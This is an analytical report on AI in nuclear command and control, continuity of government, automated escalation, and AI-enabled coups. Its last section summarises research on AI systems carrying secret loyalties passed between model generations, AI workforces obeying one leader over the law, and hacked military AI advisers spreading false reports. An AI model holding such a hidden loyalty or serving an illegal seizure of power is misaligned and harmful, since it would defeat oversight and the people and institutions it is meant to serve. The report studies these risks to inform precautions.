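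These numbers illustrate the danger but do not estimate it. Real attacks rarely come close to 99 per cent, and a government can protect its launchers with decoys and tunnels and by moving them more often. Submarines are even harder to find, because the ocean is vast and noisy and software cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up. But the government does not know how well its rival's software works. If it assumes the worst, it may spread its weapons out, put them on higher alert or give local commanders more authority, all of which could look like preparations for an attack.

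Attacks on nuclear-capable forces do not always lead to nuclear use. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones (some of them AI-guided, according to Ukraine) destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But it still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the case is weak evidence of how a state would respond if it feared losing all its nuclear forces.

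Better tracking of submarines would also undermine the simplest remedy for short warning times, which is for the president to wait. A president can wait because the submarines will survive an attack. One who came to doubt that would again face pressure to launch on warning.

### Systems that react to each other

Two automated systems can escalate a confrontation even when both work as designed and neither is programmed to start a fight. Suppose two states patrol a border with drones, and each state's software responds to the other's last deployment by sending 1.2 times as many. If one side sends 10 drones, the other sends 12, and the first then sends about 14. After ten replies, the number is 10 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 62, roughly six times the starting level.

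Whether a person can interrupt depends on the speed of the replies. If an officer needs five minutes to notice the pattern and stop it, the growth in that time would be:

| Time per reply | Replies in five minutes | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | None |
| 1 minute | 5 | 2.5 times |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 6.2 times |
| 10 seconds | 30 | About 240 times |

No state has enough drones for the last row, so the spiral would stop when one side ran out or moved on to something more dangerous. One side can also stop it by holding back. If one system responds with 1.2 times the other's last move and the other responds with 0.8 times, each pair of responses multiplies the number of drones by 0.96, so the number slowly falls. The restrained side would be outnumbered for a while, and its commanders may refuse to accept that in a crisis.

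Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers used software that set each one's price from the other's. One charged about 1.27 times its rival's price, and the other charged slightly less than its rival. The price of a biology textbook about flies passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

There is no public evidence that any state lets software raise its nuclear alert in response to a rival's software. Escalation between automated systems seems more likely to begin among drones, cyber defences or air-defence radars. A nuclear warning centre might then interpret their activity as preparation for an attack. Hays expects rival nuclear command systems to interact more directly as China and Russia adopt AI, and thinks feedback between opaque systems could shorten reaction times.

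AI Frontiers adds that no government will reveal what its military AI can do, so the first real encounter between two such systems may come in a live crisis. Governments could test their systems against imitations of a rival's beforehand, but they would be guessing how the real one behaves.

### Would a government hand over the launch decision?

AI Frontiers makes the fullest case that fears of AI launching nuclear weapons are misplaced. It argues that political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give up their most important decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. Nuclear targets are also mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces need AI less for them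 than for finding a drone crew.

AI Frontiers argues that the danger is people making decisions based on worse information. It attributes this to an arms race that makes every side feel less secure, deception and error that lead to miscalculation, and weapons that leave less time to think. It recommends that governments put less effort into symbolic bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and more into limits on weapons such as hypersonic missiles.

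The AI Frontiers argument about deliberate delegation is convincing for a state with secure leaders and forces, but weaker for a regime that fears losing its leaders and trusts no successor. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automated retaliation system, under roughly those conditions. The argument also depends on leaders refusing to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That refusal offers little protection if the machine has shaped the warning on which they base their judgement, possibly without their knowledge.

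### What states have promised

Governments have made several commitments to human control, but the commitments cover different things.

| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
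| US Congress, Section 1638, December 2024 | Execution of the president's decision, through "positive human actions" | Statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems, including those with AI | Not binding |

The 2022 pledge covers "informing" a decision as well as "deciding", so people would have to stay involved in producing the assessment a president receives of whether missiles are coming. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi would let software produce that assessment by itself, as long as a person made the final decision. Shanahan notes that the 2022 text does not mention AI. American officials also put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version omitted it.

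Section 1638 of the annual defence act for 2025 says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It states policy but does not create an offence or cut off funding. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a stronger bill that would have barred the use of federal funds for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

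*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) was the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for it on 1 December 2025, nine voted against it and 44 abstained. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against the resolution or abstained. RSIS still sees it as a useful basis for further talks.

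A country can vote against the resolution without supporting machine control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with the Trump administration's wider resistance to international rules on AI. American diplomats objected that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Nuclear-armed states also tend to resist any text in which other countries tell them how to run their weapons.

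Little had improved by December 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In July a group including Nobel laureates and AI specialists issued an appeal from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. At that conference, 75 member states called for full human control, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a Telugu article published on 5 December.

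None of these commitments specifies how much a person must know, or how long they must have, before their approval counts as control. A president might learn of an attack from a warning that one model has merged from several sources, see three options ranked by another model, and approve the top one in 90 seconds. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement because a person made the decision, but the president would have had no real chance to find out whether the warning was true. A workable definition of control would have to specify which evidence must reach the president unmerged and who must be free to disagree. It might also set a minimum time for questioning the warning, though planners who want to keep the option of launching on warning would resist that.

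### Firebreaks

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would prevent AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. He does not specify a design. In the drone example, a firebreak might stop each system after three replies until an officer gave approval, so the numbers could grow only about 1.7 times before a person looked at them. Stock exchanges already use such pauses. During the American "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second halt in one futures market stopped the fall in prices there.

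A financial exchange can halt every trader at once, but no authority can force two hostile states to pause. Each state would have to install its own halt mechanism and trust the other to do the same. Software is also much harder to inspect than a missile silo. A government might let inspectors watch a demonstration, but it could change the code after they left.

Deciding what the firebreak should block is also difficult. An order to fire is an obvious case. Moving launchers out of their garrison is less clear, because a state may do it to protect them and its rival may see it as preparation for an attack. A rule that covers such moves could leave forces exposed while they wait for approval, but a rule that omits them could allow the one that starts an escalation.

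The Federation of American Scientists uses the same word for an administrative rule. Under this rule, a tool an agency has approved for support work could not take on a more sensitive task without new tests, review and authorisation. For example, a maintenance program may predict which missiles are most likely to fail. In a crisis, a planner could use those predictions to choose which missiles to fire first. The same software would then be influencing a nuclear strike without having been tested for that use.

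A government could adopt an administrative firebreak immediately because it requires no treaty. The firebreak would work only if officials recorded every AI tool whose output reaches nuclear planners, including tools that belong to other agencies. In 2025, Shanahan called for studies of these indirect links because there may be no time in a crisis to ask how AI shaped the advice.

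## What could go wrong if AI fills in for missing leaders in an emergency?

Very little public work considers what AI should do in a continuity-of-government plan. One of the few discussions that touch on it is Hays's warning about "de-facto devolution", in which a rerouted network leaves a successor in charge while the president is still alive. Most writing on AI and continuity is about companies. For example, *Decision integrity under attack* argues that an AI-enabled attack may leave an organisation's operations looking normal while its decisions get worse. Some governments have begun to write rules. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 33* requires agencies to plan for the backup and recovery of AI systems, which is a different problem from deciding what those systems may do when the people in charge are gone.

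The best evidence on that second problem comes from older cases. One is a Soviet system for retaliating after the country's leaders had died, and the others are emergencies in which officials lost contact with one another or didn't know what was happening. These cases are well documented, but we can only infer how AI would have changed them.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a nuclear strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. They had some reason to, as a 1980 American directive, PD-59, made the Soviet leadership a target, and NATO was preparing to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin thought could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. The Soviet Union responded by building Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if its leaders were killed, which entered service in the mid-1980s.

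David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a history of the period, explained the system in an interview, Daily Kos' *If you would understand anything, observe its beginning and its development* (2009). A Soviet leader who received a warning could switch Perimeter on and so avoid deciding within minutes whether to launch. The decision then passed to three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground outside Moscow, who had to check three conditions:

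- the leadership had switched the system on
- all communication with the Kremlin and the military commanders had stopped
- seismic and other sensors showed that nuclear weapons had struck

If all three conditions held, the officers could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Perimeter therefore combined pre-delegation with a passive trigger. The system may also have waited between 15 minutes and an hour if its sensors detected an explosion but the line to the leadership still worked, according to Gizmodo Australia.

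Witnesses disagree about whether a launch required the officers. Hoffman said that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version, the original "Dead Hand", and rejected it as too risky. General Andrian Danilevich, a former adviser to the General Staff, also said that development of automatic triggers had stopped because they were dangerous and unreliable. But several other former officials said the automatic version was deployed, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

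General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, made the most direct claim. He told American researchers in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would set off the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarizes the interview from notes, so it is weak evidence on a point that depends on exact wording.

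When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official who was in the room, then said his department had considered all of the early 1980s a crisis, "a pre-wartime period". Leaders who shared that view might have left the system on for years.

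The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which is odd for a deterrent, and Hoffman thinks this was a dangerous mistake. Nicholas Thompson, who investigated the system for *Wired*, says the Soviets also built it "to deter themselves" (quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine*, 2009). A leader who is certain that his country will retaliate even if he is killed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This is the best argument for such a system, and it doesn't require secrecy or full automation.

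Perimeter probably still exists. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was in place but on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, the rocket forces' chief of staff in the mid-1990s, has since said that Russia modernised it, according to *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Russian Defense Policy's translation of a Russian news report.

### The American proposal for a "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated response system of its own because new weapons were leaving presidents too little time. By one estimate they quote, a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

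The proposed American system would go well beyond Perimeter, as its proponents acknowledge. Perimeter's officers had to wait until nuclear explosions were detected and contact with Moscow was lost. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, possibly while the president was alive and reachable. During the 1979 false alarm, such a system could have ordered a real response to the training tape if it had relied on the same data.

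Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title suggests. They considered three alternatives: forces that could absorb a first strike, a policy of pre-emptive attack, and new missiles near an adversary's borders to push it into arms control. They admitted that AI has many failures and that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. They wrote that whether the United States built the AI system was "not our primary concern", so long as the country dealt with the shrinking time to respond. Nevertheless, Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) summed up their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's nuclear expansion and Russia's threats over Ukraine.

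Even specialists who favour more AI in nuclear systems mostly reject automated launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes two of them, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who insist on a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons. Critics warn that automated systems could be hacked, among other dangers. In war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, some groups of players had a secret way to disable the opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack. An enemy may therefore be more likely to strike if it believes it can disable the automated system meant to deter it.

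The first alternative also weakens the case for the proposal, since a president whose weapons would survive an attack would not have to retaliate immediately. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership, but faster retaliation would not save the people hit by the first missiles either.

### Are automated threats more believable?

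A government might also automate retaliation to make its threats convincing. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state is close to suicidal, so that state may assume no leader would do it. An automated system would retaliate without a leader having to decide to. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

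Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in Britain with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All participants first read a version in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat, which either Putin or an AI system would carry out.

In the first study, of 800 members of the public, people put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin would carry it out himself. The share who strongly opposed defying him was also higher, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent. A second study, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

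The third study, of 117 members of Parliament, matters most because politicians would decide whether to back down. The MPs thought the two threats were about equally likely to lead to nuclear use (38.5 per cent for Putin's and 39.1 per cent for the automated one), but they were about 9 points less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or that they expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down to a machine.

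The experiments give a government only a modest reason to automate. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, whereas a real adversary would have to prove that it was. The public also thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation, by more than 13 points in the first study, though the MPs saw no significant difference. The scenario concerned blackmail by a living leader, so it gives little indication of whether automation would add much to a threat to retaliate after a leader's death, which submarines already make credible.

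### Mistaking a dead line for a dead leader

Losing contact with leaders is poor evidence that they have died. On 24 November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command lost its links to NORAD and to the missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, at the same time. The lines were supposed to follow separate routes, so an attack seemed a likely explanation, and bomber crews prepared to take off. A B-52 flying near Thule then reported that the base was intact. An overheated motor at a single relay station in Colorado had cut every line.

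Software that watched for the loss of a government could use many more signals, such as leaders' phones, official vehicles, broadcasts and seismic readings. This would help if the signals failed for different reasons, but a large power cut or cyberattack could cut off most of them together, and an enemy who wanted to create confusion might do so on purpose. Designers would also have hardly any real examples to train or test the software on. All this is inference, since no government is known to use such a system.

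The harm from a mistake would depend on what the software did next. If it only alerted a duty officer, who then tried a radio and sent a courier, the mistake might cause an hour's delay. If it also made the communications network accept the successor's orders, the living president's orders could stop going through. Two leaders would then each be acting in good faith on information from the system.

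In case its leaders are killed, Britain has each prime minister write "letters of last resort" to the commanders of its nuclear-armed submarines, who open them only if they conclude that the government has been destroyed. One of their checks, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The commanders can also wait before acting, because their submarines are hidden.

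### Who is lawfully in command?

Succession can become confused without any forgery. After a gunman shot President Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters "I am in control here" and wrongly placed himself next in line after the vice president. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow cut the telephone lines at Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home and announced that he was too ill to govern.

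AI makes it easier to impersonate leaders. In March 2022 hackers put a forged video on a Ukrainian news site that appeared to show President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky soon answered it with a real video. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress.

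Neither forgery caused much harm, partly because the real person could deny it. In a continuity emergency, the real person may be dead or out of reach, and the people receiving the order may never have spoken to the successor who appears to be giving it. Nuclear orders are better protected because they depend on codes. But a code proves only that the sender has it, and doesn't show which of two people is the lawful president. Civilian agencies, state governors and police often have to verify orders with much weaker evidence, such as a familiar voice or an official email address.

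Forgery also gives people an excuse to ignore genuine orders. A governor who dislikes an instruction from an unfamiliar acting president could claim to suspect a fake, and proving the order genuine might take hours. Forgery-detection software would give only a probability, so a staff officer would still need another way to reach the sender, such as calling back on a number agreed in advance.

### Advice in an understaffed bunker

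On 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney was in the shelter under the White House when reports arrived of a hijacked aircraft approaching Washington. Between about 10:10 and 10:15, he authorised fighters to shoot it down. The aircraft, United 93, had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The 9/11 Commission concluded that aviation officials may have been following it on a display that showed its projected path rather than its actual radar return.

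The display was far simpler than modern AI, but the situation was much like the one an alternate site would face. A few people had minutes to act on second-hand information, with no independent view of the sky. Air-defence officers further down the chain limited the danger. They received the authorisation but did not pass it to their pilots, partly because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out.

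A small team using a decision-support system would probably be more exposed to its errors than a full headquarters staff. At headquarters, a lawyer, a regional specialist and someone who has seen the system fail may all review a recommendation. At an alternate site, one person may be doing the work of all three after a night without sleep. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such a person could accept the system's recommendations too easily, though none of them tested relocated staff. A leader could also mistake the system's fluent summary for the agreed view of a department that no longer exists.

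After using AI for a long time, the team could also become unable to work at full capacity without it. Fuqua warns of this on a personal blog about business but offers little evidence.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Emergency measures tend to last because someone has to decide to end them, and nobody has an urgent reason to do so. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

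Automation can also make emergency measures harder to end. Suppose that after an attack an agency lets software freeze suspicious bank accounts and issue travel permits. When the emergency ends, officials would have to find every rule they changed, revoke the temporary log-ins, and decide what to do about people still on the lists. If the staff who wrote the rules have left, officials may find it simpler to leave the rules running. A temporary official whose log-in still works can keep issuing orders that the software accepts after his legal authority has lapsed.

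Governments also put information collected for one emergency to other uses. Singapore's government first said it would use data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing app only for tracing. In January 2021 it acknowledged that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then restricted such use to serious crimes, and the government later shut the programme down. Singapore could make these changes because its legislature was sitting and the public could complain, neither of which is certain after a catastrophe. A leader might also deliberately keep the emergency measures in place.

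### When backup sites fail together

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever disabled the original. Continuity planners have traditionally placed backup sites far apart, but distance does not protect the sites from a failure in something they share, such as an AI model, a supplier or the cloud data centres that store their files and run their software.

Suppose a government has three sites, and the AI system at each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If a tenth of each site's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables all three, the chance rises to about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The possibility of three separate failures at once adds very little to that total.

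| Proportion of each site's failures that are shared | Chance that all three sites fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |

The figures are illustrative, but they show that money is better spent on reducing the weakness the sites share than on adding another site. A fourth site with the same weakness would leave the risk at about one in a thousand. Cutting the shared proportion from 10 to 1 per cent would reduce it tenfold, even if no single site became more reliable.

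Shared failures are fairly common in ordinary computing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and spare machines running the same software were no help. A supplier can also become unavailable for legal or political reasons, as Anthropic nearly did when President Trump barred agencies from using its products. The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of release, which could cause another shared failure if every site receives a flawed model in the same month.

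A wrong answer from an AI model can be harder to notice than a crash. An acting president who asks two bunkers whether an attack is continuing might hear the same wrong answer from both, without knowing that the same model produced it.

### The case for using AI

In a bunker, AI may be a new president's only source of advice. Under the American line of succession, the presidency could pass to the secretary of agriculture, who might never have attended a nuclear briefing. If the specialists are dead, a system that can search treaties, war plans and legal opinions could preserve some of their knowledge. It could identify which presidential powers require a written declaration, or which surviving official knows most about the electricity grid.

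AI could also speed up the return to normal government. Much of that work is matching incomplete records, such as lists of survivors, payrolls and delegations of authority. Software could draft those lists for people to check, and could flag every emergency power still in use.

These benefits mostly come from finding and organising information, and don't require a system that declares leaders dead, decides who succeeds them or issues orders. Even the argument that a guaranteed response lets leaders wait applies as well to Perimeter's officers or Britain's letters as to a machine.

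### Precautions

Any system that transfers serious authority when leaders fail to respond should require two kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and a person to confirm them. A short delay would give missing leaders time to make contact. Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, reportedly had such a delay even for a nuclear war, so a civilian agency should be able to wait too.

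Each site also needs a manual fallback. Staff should have printed orders of succession and delegations of authority, and a way to check a person's identity without the main network. Crisis Response Journal recommends keeping face-to-face and analogue communication ready for an emergency involving AI. This is cheap, but someone must update the printed documents whenever an official leaves.

Using different suppliers would reduce common-cause failure if their systems are truly independent. Two products may use the same underlying model or run in the same data centre, so buyers would have to check both for each product. Even unrelated models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. Using different systems also costs more and requires staff to learn two tools, a serious drawback when they may have to use either one in a crisis. A sensible compromise might be to use one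 AI system at headquarters and, at the alternate site, a simpler one that runs without an outside connection.

Exercises should include a day without AI, during which planners record which essential functions stop and how long the others take. A second exercise could leave the AI on but plant errors in its advice, such as a false report that the vice president is dead. If the team acts on the report without calling anyone to confirm it, the planners have found a weakness that an ordinary test of backup and recovery would miss.

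Finally, authority granted in an emergency should expire unless someone renews it, and the software should enforce the expiry date by cancelling log-ins and halting automated measures. The period should depend on the power, so payments to hospitals could continue for months, while authority to detain people or use force might last a few days. Too short a period could leave a damaged government without powers it needs, so someone must be able to extend them even under bad conditions. That should be a court or surviving members of the legislature, because an acting leader who can renew his own authority could keep it indefinitely.

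## Could officials use AI to seize power or to keep it?

A leader who wants to take power illegally, or to keep emergency powers after they should have lapsed, needs soldiers to surround the parliament, technicians to take broadcasters off the air, and civil servants to keep the government running. AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation the leader needs. Current systems can already do some of the clerical work of repression, such as reading messages and drafting charges, but they cannot replace the soldiers. An elected leader who uses AI to remove checks gradually is therefore a more immediate danger than a coup carried out by robots.

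### Why coups need cooperation

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why about half of coups fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. He rejects the common comparisons to a battle or an election, according to War on the Rocks. Officers on the ground cannot easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Most try to join whichever side they expect to win.

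Coup plotters try to make success look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and it can mean bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. In Turkey in July 2016, rebel soldiers seized the state broadcaster and made a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken control. President Erdoğan then appeared by video call on a private channel and urged his supporters into the streets. Anyone waiting to see who would win now knew that he was free, and the coup had collapsed by morning.

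The need for many participants protects a government even if nearly all of them would go along. Suppose each necessary participant independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or leaking the plan, and one refusal or leak is enough to stop it. The chance that the plan survives is then 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each participant:

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses or leaks |
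|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

In a real coup, people do not decide independently. Suppose that half the time everyone thinks the coup is winning and nobody refuses, and the other half each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 5 per cent, but a plan that needs 100 people now survives about 50 per cent of the time. Plotters also recruit people they trust, and many refusals do no damage. Sixty troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 because the rest of the army did not stop them.

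Copies of an AI model are even less independent than officers. They will usually respond to the same order in much the same way, so a thousand copies count as roughly one participant. If a plotter replaced 95 of the 100 people with copies of a single model, and the model and each remaining person had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the plan would depend on six separate decisions and survive about 74 per cent of the time. The plotter could also test the orders on a copy in private, which is much less risky than sounding out a colonel who may report it.

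### Loyalty and access

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest account of how AI could weaken this protection. They consider future systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They estimate that the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of such systems by 2030 if the systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

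One of the three risk factors that "AI-Enabled Coups" identifies is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys one leader rather than the law or the institution. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country facing a military rival rushes to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. If a later leader gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

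Someone could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Davidson and his co-authors think the head of an AI company would be best placed to do this. Once AI does most of the company's research, the chief executive could tell the systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass it on until one helps design or control military equipment. This would be very difficult today because it would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice.

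The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. That delay would matter more if AI began to improve itself. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software advances alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would be like the gap between GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic, and ChatGPT.

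These factors reinforce one another. A company head whose AI researchers answer only to him can order them to build secret loyalties into the company's models, with no employee to object. If those models are also far ahead of everyone else's, outside auditors may lack the skill to find the loyalties. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and then which of those systems would obey an order to arrest the opposition.

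Different officials would start from different positions:

| Who | Existing advantage | Most likely use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Formal command of the armed forces, emergency powers | Openly loyal systems in the army and civil service |
| Senior military officials | Influence over procurement, clearance for secret cyber tools | Taking over or disabling military systems |
| Head of an AI company or state AI project | Control over how models are built and who may use them | Secret loyalties, exclusive access |

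Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A plotter could give orders to systems that were set up to obey him, activate a secret loyalty in the systems, hack them, or use AI to design and build a private force quickly and in secret. The first three require that armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons widely.

AI could also help human soldiers carry out an ordinary coup. In one of their scenarios, rebel officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and make it tell everyone that the coup has broad support. This would be Singh's "making a fact" on a very large scale. Maven would be an obvious target in the United States. But officers could still telephone one another, and a single general announcing that his troops had not joined might undo the deception.

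### Sudden coups and gradual takeovers

A sudden coup has an obvious moment when people can refuse to cooperate. Elected leaders who remove checks on their power usually avoid one. They replace a few judges, change the election rules and prosecute a newspaper for tax offences, and each step may be legal or nearly so. Political scientists call this backsliding and cite Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples.

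Democratic backsliding still needs officials to do the work, and some of them stall, resign or talk to journalists. AI could do more of this work and leave fewer people in a position to object. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can audit one return in a hundred. With AI, it could examine every return filed by opposition donors, and each audit would be lawful even though the choice of targets was political. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about AI loyal to the executive in bodies that exist to check executive power, such as electoral commissions.

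Governments that live off oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. If AI companies came to provide most of a state's revenue, its leaders might likewise have less reason to keep citizens prosperous. Strikes would also do less harm to an economy that ran mostly on machines. This would require a much more automated economy than any today.

A leader can gain power without causing a lasting loss of self-government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) offers a useful test for claims of lasting loss, which is whether they explain why the available means of correction would fail. In Poland, the governing party weakened the courts and took control of public broadcasting over eight years, but it lost its majority in the 2023 election and left office. To make a similar government permanent, AI would have to help it avoid losing an election or ignore the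 result. Selective prosecutions and better propaganda might prevent a loss, but a government that ignored the result would still need enough people to enforce its decision.

### What emergencies add

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors with furniture, and 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

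The declaration gave Yoon's orders a legal form, which was probably why the troops went at all. But many of them moved slowly once they saw what they had to do. An autonomous force built to obey the president might have reached the chamber before the vote. It might also have stayed where it was, if its designers had barred it from acting against the legislature. Either way, the designers would have made a decision that individual soldiers and police officers made in Seoul.

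An emergency helps a gradual takeover by giving a leader reasons to deploy AI quickly and with little scrutiny. Like other emergency measures, the systems may stay in place after the emergency ends. Davidson and colleagues also imagine a leader who stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and uses the alarm to claim emergency powers.

The danger could be greatest when a continuity plan is in effect, although no published study examines this case. The legislature may be scattered, and an acting leader may be working with a few dozen people at an alternate site. Without AI, the leader would need to bring the surviving civil servants back to work, and they could insist on a return to ordinary rules. If AI systems were already doing the civil servants' jobs, the leader could put off recalling them. Each month of delay would leave fewer people who knew how the old arrangements worked.

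### What surveillance adds

Surveillance once required a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and a larger number of informants. Even so, it could listen to only a small part of what people said.

Language models make it cheaper to monitor what people say and write. Suppose 16 million people, roughly the population of East Germany, each speak or write 10,000 words a day, and a language model can process a million words for 10 cents. Processing everything would cost $16,000 a day, or about $6 million a year. The price is an assumption, and collecting the words would cost far more than processing them, but a government with access to phones and messaging services would already have many of them. Some AI companies forbid the use of their models for mass surveillance, but a state could use models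 that anyone can download.

Most of the people such a system flagged would be harmless, for the same reason that most flagged ship manifests are. These errors would matter less to a ruler who wanted to frighten people than to an officer deciding whether to board a ship. A system that is often wrong may even frighten more people, because nobody can be sure what is safe to say.

In a sudden coup, surveillance could help plotters to find legislators before they gather, or to intercept officers who are organising resistance. It could also help a lawful government to detect the plot. Whoever controls the system during the coup has the advantage. In a gradual takeover, the government nearly always has the advantage, because the opposition lacks its data.

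Surveillance does not guarantee obedience. The Stasi knew that a large protest was coming in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. About 70,000 people marched, and the police and troops assembled there held back. The regime was no longer sure that they would carry out a massacre.

### Does the argument hold up?

Davidson and his co-authors say their three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. A coup by robot soldiers would require such AI, as would secret loyalties that survive expert inspection. Backsliding depends on it less, because a government does not need superhuman AI to read messages or pick out opponents' tax returns. Critics who dismiss the whole argument as science fiction therefore overlook backsliding, which needs the least new technology.

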